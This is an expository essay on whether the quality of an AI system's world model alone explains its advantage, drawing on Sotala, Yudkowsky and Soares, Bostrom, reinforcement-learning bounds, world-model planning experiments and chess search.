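# Can model quality alone explain the advantage of highly capable AI systems?

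## What the claim says and what counts as model quality

In artificial intelligence research, a *world model* is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen, including what its own actions would lead to. One account of highly capable AI attributes its entire advantage over people to a better world model. Such a system would have a more accurate picture of how molecules, markets or people behave, and that accuracy would be enough to produce better results. The account appeals partly because it makes "superintelligence", which usually means an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every field, somewhat less mysterious. On this account, superintelligence requires only a much better version of an ability people already have, such as the one forecasters use to predict the weather.

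From here on, an *advantage* means better results than a rival gets at the same aim, whether in science, technology, markets or conflict. A system could predict better than its rival and still lack an advantage, because a forecast changes nothing unless it informs a choice and there is some means of acting on that choice.

### An argument from human expertise

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala made an argument that comes close to this account. He was responding to sceptics who argue that the world's unpredictability limits how useful intelligence can be. Small measurement errors grow the further ahead one predicts, and for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more data and computing. Sotala accepted that these limits are real but doubted that humans are anywhere near them.

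Sotala's argument starts from a definition by two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He restates this in terms of learning, so that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can learn, from few observations, to predict which of its actions will bring the most reward. Under this restatement, the agent predicts how useful an action will be, rather than an event such as tomorrow's weather. Sotala then assumes that human expertise also amounts to predicting which actions best further one's goals.

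Sotala draws on Gary Klein's studies of decisions under pressure and Anders Ericsson's work on practice to describe expertise as a stock of good *mental representations*, a loose term for the structures in which the brain holds whatever it is thinking about. Experts use these representations for pattern recognition and mental simulation. A firefighter who recognizes a typical garage fire knows at once which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how crews normally respond. Experts use mental simulation when a situation looks unfamiliar. A firefighter working out how to rescue someone from an awkward spot may imagine several ways of attaching a harness and check whether each would put a dangerous load on the body. Novices deliberate more than experts but still choose badly because they do not know what is relevant.

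Representations improve through practice, but only where practice brings feedback. Weather forecasters become good because they face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new puzzle each time and may never find out. The subject must also contain learnable regularities, and Sotala follows Klein and Daniel Kahneman in holding that long-range political forecasting offers almost none.

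This account extends easily to machines, because machine-learning systems also pick out the cues that matter, and some learn to estimate how valuable different states of the world are and act to reach the valuable ones. Since nobody has offered a serious rival account of expertise, Sotala assumes that a superintelligence's abilities would depend, "at least in part", on getting its models right. That qualifier is missing from an earlier version, Sotala's 2016 preprint, which also reached a stronger conclusion, that takeover by an AI in days or weeks was still "within the range of plausibility". The revised paper concludes only that there is a reasonable chance that AI would substantially outperform people in many domains.

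So the dependence on accurate models is an assumption. The lack of a competing account is a fair reason to work with it but a poor reason to think that nothing else matters. Sotala infers that machines could improve on people at both halves of expertise. They could run larger simulations (the preprint cites Klein's finding that human ones tend to stop at about three causal factors and six transitions), and they could learn faster from less data. He supports the first point with the record of unusually accurate amateur forecasters. He never infers that accuracy suffices, so the claim that model quality alone explains the advantage goes further than he does. He treats having good representations and using them in simulations as separate components, and he says that many of the hypothetical advantages seem to depend on computing power.

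One of Klein's cases, which Sotala retells, shows how the word "representation" can hide the difference between having an accurate model and noticing that a model is wrong. A fire lieutenant and his crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house, with little effect. The room was too hot for a small fire and too quiet for so much heat. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed behind them. The fire was in a basement that he did not know existed. Sotala uses the story to explain intuition as an automatic comparison of a situation with stored patterns. But it is awkward evidence for the power of an accurate model, because the lieutenant's model was good for ordinary kitchen fires but wrong for this one. The crew survived because he noticed the mismatch and had a sound response to not knowing what was going on.

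### One commuter, five terms

An example that involves no expertise helps to distinguish these things. Suppose a commuter has to catch the 8:40 train and can reach the station by bus or bicycle. The bus gets her there in time on 80 per cent of mornings and the bicycle on 95 per cent.

Her *world model* is whatever lets her predict things like how often the bus is late, how rain slows it, and what would happen if she cycled. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, this model is a set of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each the chance of ending up in situation s′ after taking action a in situation s. The simplest way to learn these probabilities is to divide the number of times that taking a in s led to s′ by the number of times she took a in s.

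Her *policy* is the rule by which she picks an action in each situation, for instance "take the bus, but go back for the bicycle if it has not come by 8:15". She may have reasoned her way to this rule or formed it by habit. A *value function* estimates how good a situation is for reaching the goal. If she is at the stop at 8:25 with no bus in sight, she can sense that her situation is bad without working out what will happen next. *Planning* means choosing by comparing predicted consequences, as when she thinks through both the bus and the bicycle and takes the one that looks better. *Search* is the part of planning that works through many possible sequences of actions. Her two options require almost no search, but a trip with ten decision points and three options at each would have 59,049 possible sequences.

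A machine's world model can be separate from the planning that uses it. In a 1990 paper, Sutton described Dyna, a family of designs for systems that learn a world model as they operate and use it to plan. Learning the model and planning with it are distinct operations in these systems.

The *Brier score* measures how accurate the predictions are. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better:

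Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given on occasion i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the commuter gives the bus an 80 per cent chance of arriving in time for the train on each of five mornings, and it does so on four, then four gaps of 0.2 and one of 0.8 give a score of 0.16. A neighbour who says 50 per cent every day scores 0.25, and one who says 100 per cent every day scores 0.20. Some authors add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it is on. Sotala uses the doubled scale, where 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score and guessing 50 per cent every time scores 0.5.

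### Prediction and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence differently. They define it by the work it does, much as one might define an engine as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion, and they divide that work into prediction and steering. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe. Steering is bringing about chosen outcomes, which includes planning, design and getting round obstacles. The stock market is their example of something that predicts well in a narrow field. Their example of narrow steering is the chess program Stockfish, which moves the game towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

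Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two because outcomes provide a way to score predictions but no comparable way to score destinations. Even for predictions, the scoring rule needs care. Suppose a trainer rewards a system in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and the most likely outcome occurs 80 per cent of the time. Reporting honest probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second product.) Claiming certainty about the most likely outcome earns an average of 0.8, so this rule encourages false confidence. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. It also gives the same total whether one treats "blue and dry" as one question or two, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares no other rule that rewards honesty does this.

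From this they conclude that minds with the same starting information will tend to converge on the same predictions as they improve. That seems right for predictors near perfection, but which of two imperfect predictors is more accurate can depend on the scoring rule. The neighbour who was always certain of the bus has a better Brier score than the one who always said 50 per cent (0.20 against 0.25, where lower is better), yet under the logarithmic rule a single wrong prediction gives him an infinite penalty.

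Steering, by contrast, has what Yudkowsky and Soares describe as a free parameter, which is where to go. Two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares rely here on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. As they summarise it, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities and a *utility function*, which fixes how outcomes trade off against each other. Observing the world can correct the probabilities, but there is no comparable check on the utilities.

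Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence is dangerous because it could steer toward any goal. The freedom to choose a goal matters much less for explaining an advantage, because an advantage compares rivals with the same goal. That leaves the other part of steering, the skill of reaching the goal. They concede in a footnote that some steering strategies may be good whatever the goal, just as one can teach somebody to drive without knowing where they will want to go. Their chess example shows why this skill matters, since a competent human player knows how the pieces move exactly as well as Stockfish does.

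Prediction and steering also overlap. Good prediction requires steering, they point out, because someone has to design the experiment, notice halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets, and get them. Even deciding what to think about next takes some steering. This makes it harder to credit an advantage to the model, since a system may have a more accurate model because it planned its earlier inquiries better.

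### Three readings of "model quality"

On the narrowest reading, a good model accurately predicts what will happen. Suppose the commuter has taken the bus every day for years, and her forecasts of her own mornings are as good as forecasts of that bus can be. She has never cycled, so she has no trips from which to estimate how cycling would go, and her bus forecasts contain no information about this better option. If the claim is that this kind of accuracy is enough for an advantage, it is bold, and it fails wherever the best action is one that nobody has been taking.

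A second reading asks for accuracy about what would follow from each possible action. This is what "model quality" means from here on, unless a section says otherwise. With such a model the claim becomes serious. Write P(o | a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) for how much the outcome is worth. The best action is then the one with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

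where the sum runs over all outcomes. The model supplies P and the goal supplies U. Given both of them exactly, plus unlimited computing, the right choice is a matter of arithmetic, and in that idealised sense an accurate model really is all that a system with a goal would need. The commuter can do the arithmetic at breakfast. A chess player has the rules complete and could not finish it in a lifetime. How much the word "alone" can bear depends on how far real problems sit from the breakfast end, and that is a question evidence can settle.

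The *broad reading* counts more things as part of the model: knowledge of which situations are good and which actions work. The value function and much of the policy move inside it. Sotala reads this way for much of his paper. The mental representations he describes let experts "know the right goals for a given situation" and the steps that lead to them, and his definition of intelligence already has the agent predicting which actions pay. (Textbook usage in reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between. The model there often includes the immediate reward for each action, the fare and the fine, so to speak, without the long-run worth of being in one place or another.)

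Taken broadly, the claim is hard to deny, because a system that knows the most effective thing to do in every situation can only fall short for lack of time or means. But it then says little, roughly that the system wins because it knows how to win. It is also very hard to test. If Stockfish searches for another minute and finds a better move, a defender can say that its knowledge of good moves has improved, and can redescribe any gain from planning as a gain in model quality. An argument goes wrong if it defends the claim in the broad sense, where it is nearly a truism, and then draws a conclusion about whoever has the best forecasts, which needs one of the narrower senses.

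### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, describes three ways an intellect could surpass the human one, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parallel parts. A *quality* superintelligence does intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people do things that other animals cannot. Sotala places the kind of mind he is considering mostly under quality.

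The first two forms make trouble for the claim straight away. By definition a speed superintelligence could start with exactly the world model of the person it outpaces, and a collective one could consist of a great many copies of that person. Either might beat her at some task with no more accurate picture of anything. (All three forms describe intellects. How much money or authority a system commands is a further matter.)

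A defender of the claim can draw a reply from Bostrom's chapter. The forms differ in what the guide calls direct reach, the tasks each is especially good at, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could eventually build the others. A fast mind will use its extra time to learn, and its model will soon be better too. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Bostrom thought that "qualitative" advantages might turn out to be more important than processing power and memory. But he counts superior architectures and learning algorithms among those advantages, and a learning algorithm is a way of getting an accurate model, which is different from having one.

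### Holding the model fixed

Researchers can separate the effect of model quality from other effects by changing one thing at a time. If results change when they hold the world model fixed and vary something else, such as the planning time, the search method or the money at stake, then the model was not the only cause of the results. If they improve only the model and results stay the same, then its accuracy was not limiting the system.

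For the commuter the whole experiment fits in a small table. Suppose that at first she wrongly believes the bicycle to be slower than the bus, and later learns its true record. Suppose also that she may either take the bus from habit or compare the two and choose. Her chances of catching the train are then:

| | Takes the bus from habit | Compares, then chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the bicycle is slower | 80% | 80% |
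| Knows the bicycle's true record | 80% | 95% |

Correcting her model or dropping the habit achieves nothing on its own, but doing both adds fifteen percentage points. Someone who ran only one of the four comparisons the table allows could therefore report that accuracy makes all the difference or none, depending on which comparison they ran.

Prediction and steering are harder to separate in real systems. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that actual AIs do not have tidy modules for each. The term "AI model" can also mislead, because it refers to the whole trained network, which contains habits of action as well as predictions. An experimenter who freezes the network therefore freezes more than the world model. She can still vary the *harness*, the software around the network that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls. But a harness that lets the system take notes may improve its picture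 of the task as it works, which changes the world model too. Such an experiment is most informative when it is short, or when the experimenter can inspect the world model, as with the rules of a game.

What such an experiment can establish depends on which version of the claim it tests. If a better model is *necessary*, no system gets an advantage without one, so a single counterexample refutes the claim. One is a colleague who cycles only because her mother always did, and who catches the train 95 per cent of the time with no idea how often the bus is late. Some model is necessary for nearly everything, but the claim requires a better model than the rival's. If a better model is *sufficient*, it brings an advantage whatever else is the same, and the bottom left cell of the table is a counterexample to that. Sotala's phrase "at least in part" expresses a dependence, which is much weaker than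 sufficiency, whereas the word "alone" makes the strong account a claim of sufficiency.

The remaining version is that model quality makes up *the largest part* of the advantage. Most people who find the account persuasive would probably settle for this version, and no single counterexample can refute it. It is also the hardest to make precise. In the commuter's table, the better model adds fifteen points for someone who compares and nothing for someone who does not, so its share of the gain depends on which change comes first. A claim about the largest part can be true or false only if it specifies the task, the rival and what both of them already have.

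## Which prediction errors harm decisions

Suppose a fruit grower has to decide each evening whether to protect her trees against frost. Protection costs 20, and a frost on unprotected trees costs 100. If frost has probability p, leaving the trees alone costs 100 × p on average, so she should protect them whenever p is above 0.2.

One night the true chance of frost is 0.9 and her forecast is 0.6. Correcting the forecast to 0.9 changes nothing, because she protects the trees and pays 20 either way. On another night the true chance is 0.15 and her forecast is 0.25, so she protects the trees and pays 20. Leaving them alone would have cost only 15 on average, so correcting this smaller error saves her an average of 5. Yet the first correction improves the expected Brier score more, lowering it from 0.18 to 0.09, while the second lowers it only from 0.1375 to 0.1275.

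A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. If the true chance is 0.15, a forecast of 0.22 is off by 0.07 and leads to the wrong decision, while a forecast of 0.02 is off by 0.13 but leads to the right one.

Accuracy still limits how much she can lose. She chooses wrongly only when her forecast and the truth fall on opposite sides of 0.2, and the mistake then costs 100 times the distance between the truth and 0.2. That distance is never greater than the error in her forecast, so an error of 0.05 can cost her at most 5 a night. The size of the error puts a ceiling on her loss but does not tell her what the loss will be. (The ceiling also relies on costs that stay put. Traders face prices that move, and accurate forecasters among them can lose money.)

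### How errors build up over many steps

The grower's choice takes one step, but in a longer plan, a wrong prediction about the first step becomes the starting point for predicting the second. In reinforcement learning, the *simulation lemma* puts an upper limit on the resulting error. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kearns and Singh first proved it in 2002.

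The lemma concerns a system that moves between situations and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the largest total discounted reward the system could earn. This sum is also called the *effective horizon* because it roughly measures how far ahead the system has to look. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

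The system's world model can be wrong about rewards and about what happens next. Write ε_R for the largest error in the expected reward of any step. For the second kind of error, take the probabilities of all possible next situations and add up the absolute differences between the model and reality. Write ε_T for the largest such total. Half of ε_T is then the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Finally, let V be the average discounted reward that a policy really earns and V̂ the amount that the model predicts for the same policy. The lemma, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, is

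|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The harm from reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, while the harm from errors about next situations grows roughly with the square of the horizon. This is because a wrong next situation spoils the predictions for all the steps after it, whereas a wrong reward affects only one step.

Lobel and Parr show that this ceiling is much too high for long horizons. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They track the share that is still in the right place, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. If the model misplaces 1 per cent per step, at least 37 per cent is still in the right place after 100 steps. This gives a lower ceiling:

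|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With exact rewards and 1 per cent of the probability misplaced at each step, the two formulas allow the following errors, as a share of the largest possible total reward:

| Effective horizon | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9% | 8% |
| 100 steps | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 steps | 999% | 91% |

These figures describe the error in the model's estimate of one policy's reward. A planner that picks the policy with the highest estimate can lose at most twice as much, because the estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one picked. This maximum loss is about 17 per cent of the possible reward at a horizon of 10 steps, but over 99 per cent at 100 steps, where it guarantees almost nothing.

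All of this describes the worst case. Lobel and Parr prove that their upper bound is the lowest possible by constructing a case that reaches it. In reality, the system stays forever in a situation that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a situation that gives no reward. Every error therefore lowers the predicted value, and later steps cannot offset it. The model's estimate of the policy's value is badly wrong, but even this harms no decision, because the example has no alternative policy to choose.

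The guarantee also has a demanding condition, since ε_T has to cover every situation and every policy. Researchers usually measure error on data recorded under one policy. The survey gives a second version of the lemma for that case, which uses the average error on the recorded data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced them. That term would be large if the commuter who has only ever taken the bus planned to cycle.

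### Wrong about the world, right about the choice

A model can also be wrong at every step without harming decisions. For example, a road might lead to one of two towns with equal probability, one worth 4 and the other worth 6. A model in which the road always leads to a third town, worth 5, is wrong about every journey. But it gives the road the correct average value, so a traveller who uses it to compare this road with others will choose as well as one who uses a correct model.

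Christopher Grimm and colleagues built a theory on this idea, which they introduced in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They call a model *value equivalent* to the real environment if it gives the same answer wherever the planner calculates a value. For each policy π and value function v that the planner might use, the quantity

Σₐ π(a | s) × [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)]

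must come out the same under the model as in reality. Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in situation s, and the inner sum runs over the possible next situations s′. The condition restricts only the weighted sum, so many different sets of probabilities can satisfy it.

This freedom depends on which policies and value functions the planner will use. If the traveller later has a reason to prefer one of the two towns, the simplified road gives her the wrong value. The more policies and value functions a model has to serve, the fewer harmless errors it can make. A 2024 analysis by He and colleagues found a limit of this kind in MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own world model. The model was accurate for the kinds of play it had trained on but generalised poorly to policies it had not seen.

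### A small world with known relevance

To measure how much an error harms a decision, we need to know which facts the decision depends on. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small world where they knew by construction which facts these were. An agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid divided in two by a wall. It has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the only door in the wall and reach a goal on the far side. A perfect player needs 11 to 13 steps.

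Twelve numbers describe the state of this world. Six of them affect the best achievable result: the positions of the agent and the key (two numbers each), whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a switch that flips at every step, and two moving objects that affect nothing. This division was confirmed by changing one number at a time and checking whether the best achievable result changed.

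The experiment tested 55 world models with one standard planner. The planner considers every sequence of four moves, predicts where each would lead, and looks up the value of that situation in an exact table. It makes the first move of the best sequence, then plans again from the agent's actual situation. Forty-eight models were copies of the true rules with random noise added to their predictions, using eight noise levels for the facts that matter and six for those that do not. The other seven were neural networks that had learned the rules from data.

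For each model, the researchers calculated the *total error*, which is the average squared error over all twelve numbers and ten predicted steps, and the *decision-relevant error*, which counts only the six numbers that matter. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and how often the agent reached the goal. This correlation is −1 if a lower error always goes with a higher success rate, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Over all 55 models, it was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error.

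The clearest comparison is between two models with nearly equal total error. The model with noise only on the irrelevant facts had a total error of 0.151 and reached the goal in 97 per cent of episodes, as often as a model with no noise. The model with most of its noise on the relevant facts had a total error of 0.152 and reached the goal in 37 per cent. Even the model with the most noise on the irrelevant facts, with a total error of 1.864, succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

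Small relevant errors were harmless too. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest square, so a prediction with a small error usually still rounds to the right one. Success stayed at 97 per cent until the noise at each step reached about a tenth of a square, then fell to 85 per cent at a fifth and 37 per cent at just over a third. The grower's threshold works in the same way, since an error does no harm until it moves her forecast across 0.2. Planning further ahead made results worse for models with relevant errors, because the noise had more steps in which to push a prediction into the wrong square.

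Which facts mattered depended on the task. In a second version of the game, the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a fatal hazard. Wang, Fan and Huang compared one model with noise on the colour and another with the same noise on the flipping switch. Both had succeeded 97 per cent of the time in the original game. In the new one, the model with the noisy colour fell to 82 per cent while the other stayed at 97 per cent, even though the model with the noisy colour had a slightly lower total error (0.310 against 0.333).

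This toy world refutes the idea that total error always ranks world models correctly for planning, and it shows that the ranking can be badly wrong even when everything else is the same. It doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. Irrelevant errors are harmless by definition, as the researchers acknowledge, and their planner has no access to the irrelevant facts. The correlation of −0.25 also depends on how much irrelevant noise they added. It would have been much stronger if they had varied that noise less, since total error ranks success perfectly among the eight models with none. Nobody knows how the errors of large trained models divide between relevant and irrelevant facts.

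Results from the seven learned networks are a reason not to rely too heavily on decision-relevant error either. Both error measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, meaning that networks with larger errors tended to succeed more often. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error had trained on the six relevant facts alone, and it succeeded only 4 per cent of the time because its predictions drifted away from anything it had met in training. Another network had learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. It never learned that touching the key means carrying it, but its average errors were small because such a rare event hardly affected them. Its planner therefore found no way to reach the goal, and it never succeeded.

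In practice somebody also has to find out which facts matter. When Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate this from data, their method gave about 40 per cent of the weight to irrelevant facts, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. Including even one irrelevant fact, the colour, weakened the correlation among the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. This matters for the claim that model quality explains everything, because a system with a limited capacity for learning gains by using it on the facts that matter, and in this experiment the researchers supplied the knowledge of which facts those were.

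### Models that learn from images

Researchers have looked for the same gap in models that learn from video and control simulated robots. These models compress each image into a list of numbers, a *code*, and learn to predict the next code from the current one and an action. Given an image of the goal, a planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted code is closest to the goal's.

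Prediction error is an unreliable measure here because the model also learns the codes it has to predict. A network that gave every image the same code would predict perfectly, but its codes would carry no information about the images. Researchers therefore add another training objective to keep the codes informative. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, trained a model on prediction alone. In Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the model succeeded 2 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for random actions.

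A model with informative codes can be more accurate in one respect and still plan worse. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reproduces the published model LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a task in which a dot has to move around two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared the released model with two of Singh's own, one trained before and one after Singh corrected mistakes in how the training data were prepared. The first column of figures gives the error in predicting one step ahead, on a scale where assuming that nothing moves scores 1. The others show how often each model reached goals 25 or 100 video frames ahead in recorded episodes, within a limited number of steps.

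| | One-step error | 25 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The two more accurate models did better on near goals, but the least accurate model did much better on far goals. On far goals, the more accurate models tended to overshoot, and with 50 steps they finished further from the goal on average than random actions did. Extra time helped the least accurate model a great deal and the others very little.

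A serious confound weakens this evidence that a more accurate model can fail to plan better. The model that did best on far goals predicted from one video frame, while the other two used three. With only three models, Singh could not tell whether the difference came from the number of frames or from the accuracy. Each model came from a single training run, and each percentage is based on 50 episodes. Even the models' ranking on near goals could be due to chance, since the differences between the corrected model and the other two fell just short of statistical significance.

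Singh's paper includes an example of how misleading one model can be. In an experiment planned in advance, the earlier model reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than equally distant goals in the other room. Chance alone was extremely unlikely to produce a difference that large. With the corrected model, the difference disappeared.

A defender of model quality could also reply that one-step error on recorded data is a narrow measure, and that a model that makes its planner overshoot the goal may be a bad model of long journeys. This reply is reasonable, and it makes the claim more precise, because a "better model" must then mean one that more accurately predicts the consequences of the plans under consideration, over their whole length.

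Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, tested something close to this. In comparisons such as Singh's, changing the model also changes which plans the planner considers. To avoid this problem, Lu and colleagues froze a set of 128 candidate plans for each starting position and carried out every one in the simulator, so the real outcomes were known. Each model then had to choose from the same set.

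Three plans with true costs of 3, 5 and 9 illustrate the main point of Lu and colleagues. A model that predicts 13, 15 and 19 is wrong by 10 every time but picks the lowest-cost plan. A model that predicts 5, 4 and 9 is far closer to the truth but picks the wrong plan. Adding the same amount to every cost, or multiplying every cost by the same positive factor, leaves the order of the plans unchanged. Lu and colleagues measured the error that remains after the best such shift and rescaling, and proved that the cost of the plan a model picks exceeds that of the best plan by at most twice this remaining error. The factor of two arises, as in the simulation lemma, because the model may overrate one plan and underrate another.

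They then further trained six combinations of model and task, each in three ways. Prediction error fell in all eighteen cases, but the choice of plans improved by very different amounts. In two cases, squared error fell by the same 23 per cent. On Push-T, this training closed 57 per cent of the gap between the plans chosen using the model's predictions and those that would have been chosen using the true outcomes. On a task that involved moving a cube with a robot gripper, it closed 8 per cent, an improvement too small to distinguish from none. The remainder that can reorder plans fell by 19 per cent on Push-T and 3 per cent on the cube task. Across all eighteen cases, the reduction in this remainder had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared error.

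With a correlation of 0.61, ordinary accuracy was a fair guide in these tasks, though not the best one. Lu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions caused most of the avoidable mistakes before the extra training, which favours the model-quality account. The other possible cause, the planner's measure of closeness to the goal, led to fewer failures in every combination of model and task. Searching harder did not make up for the wrong predictions. Adding more candidate plans kept improving the choice when the planner used true outcomes, but the improvement soon levelled off with predicted outcomes. When several plans are almost equally good, the planner tends to pick the one that the model overrates most, and a longer list contains more overrated plans.

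In the remaining study, which examined single actions, Wang, Gao and colleagues took recorded steps from four simulated environments and measured how well the model predicted each recorded result. They then kept the starting point and the result fixed and changed the action slightly to reduce the prediction error. In many cases, the model's prediction for the changed action was closer to the recorded result than its prediction for the action that had produced it. When they ran thousands of these better-fitting actions in the simulator, the outcomes on average missed the recorded result.

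A model's prediction error can lead a planner to choose the wrong action. Suppose that pushing a block with force 10 moves it 10 centimetres, but the model predicts only 9 centimetres for every 10 units of force. To move the block 10 centimetres, the planner will choose a force of about 11, for which the model predicts 9.9 centimetres, and the block will overshoot.

Wang, Gao and colleagues penalised models during training for preferring such nudged actions. Success rates rose on every task for both kinds of model they tried. One model's rate rose from 82.0 to 95.8 per cent on a stricter version of TwoRoom, and from 81.4 to 84.4 per cent on Push-T. These figures average over random variations in the planner but leave out variation between training runs, which Singh's vanishing result suggests could be large. They also tuned the penalty separately for each task. The improvements on Push-T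 are small enough for the unmeasured variation and the tuning to matter, but the mismatch appeared in all four environments and does not depend on how well the penalty works.

### What broad competence requires

These experiments give the model one task at a time, so many errors can be harmless. Fewer are harmless when a system has many tasks. Suppose a thousand growers share one frost forecast. Each would lose 100 to frost, but their protection costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the true chance of frost is p and the forecast is q, the error costs each grower 50 × (p − q)² on average. Correcting a forecast of 0.6 to the true chance of 0.9 now saves 4.5 per grower, while correcting 0.25 to 0.15 saves only 0.5. Squared error is therefore the right measure for the growers as a group. General accuracy is more valuable when a system's decisions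 aren't known in advance.

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent enough at a wide range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) approximately. The proof assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, which has finitely many situations, fixed probabilities, and a way of getting from any situation to any other. It also assumes that for every goal up to some length, including goals made up of a long series of steps, the agent succeeds almost as often as the best possible agent would. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

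The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. For example, the commuter could be offered two goals for the next ten mornings, both of which require taking the bus every day. One is to be on time at least eight times, and the other is to be on time at most seven times. If she is good at choosing goals that she can achieve, her choice shows which one she is more likely to achieve. Repeating the offer with different numbers reveals the point at which she switches, which should be about eight for a bus that is on time 80 per cent of the time. Using a hundred mornings would give a more precise estimate of the probability. An agent that cares only about the next step gives no such evidence, and the theorem does not apply to it.

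The result supports the view that an agent needs a predictive model to be broadly competent over many steps. This is consistent with the gridworld example, where the colour was irrelevant to one game but decisive in the next, so an agent able to play every such game would have to predict the colour correctly. The colleague who cycles out of habit and knows nothing about the bus is not a counterexample, because she is competent at only one thing.

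The theorem does not support the claim that an accurate model is sufficient. It starts with an agent that already succeeds and shows that a model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. Proving sufficiency would mean deriving success from an accurate model, and this fails for the commuter who knows the bicycle's true record but takes the bus from habit. For the same reason, researchers who give a language agent a separate world model have to check whether the agent uses it.

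The theorem limits how wrong a competent agent's model can be, and the limit is stricter for a more competent agent. It also does not show that the more successful of two agents has the better model, because both could be well within their limits and have equally accurate models, with one making better use of what it knows.

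## Planning when the rules are known

In chess, every player can have the same perfect world model, because the rules determine the result of every move. A short program can correctly compute the position that follows any legal move. The rules do not determine which move the opponent will choose, but a player can allow for that by assuming the strongest reply. But the program cannot play well with this model alone. The rules assign a result only to finished games, so in almost every position the model gives the program no basis for choosing one move over another.

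A chess program could choose a move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are 35 × 35 = 1,225 sequences of two half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) and 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences of six. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) puts the average at roughly 30 moves, which still gives 729 million. Six half-moves are only three turns for each player, and most games last far longer. With 35 moves per position, the number of sequences for a game of 40 turns each has 124 digits. With unlimited computing, a program could still solve chess by expanding every line of play, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

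### How a policy and a value function shorten the search

A policy makes the search narrower. If it picks out three promising moves in each position, looking six half-moves ahead involves 3⁶ = 729 sequences instead of 1.8 billion. A value function makes the search shorter, because the program can stop after six half-moves and estimate who is winning instead of playing on to the end. The program then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that each player picks the move that leads to the best estimate for their side. Neither the policy nor the value function makes the program any better at predicting what a move does to the board.

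The policy and the value function can both be wrong. If the policy leaves out a winning sacrifice, searching deeper will never find it, and if the value function overrates a lost position, the search will favor moves that lead there. The strongest engines therefore discard moves more carefully. Stockfish relies on alpha-beta pruning, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Once the engine finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. At best, this cuts 1.8 billion sequences to about 86,000 without changing the answer. But it works that well only if the engine examines the strongest moves first, which requires some idea of which moves are strong.

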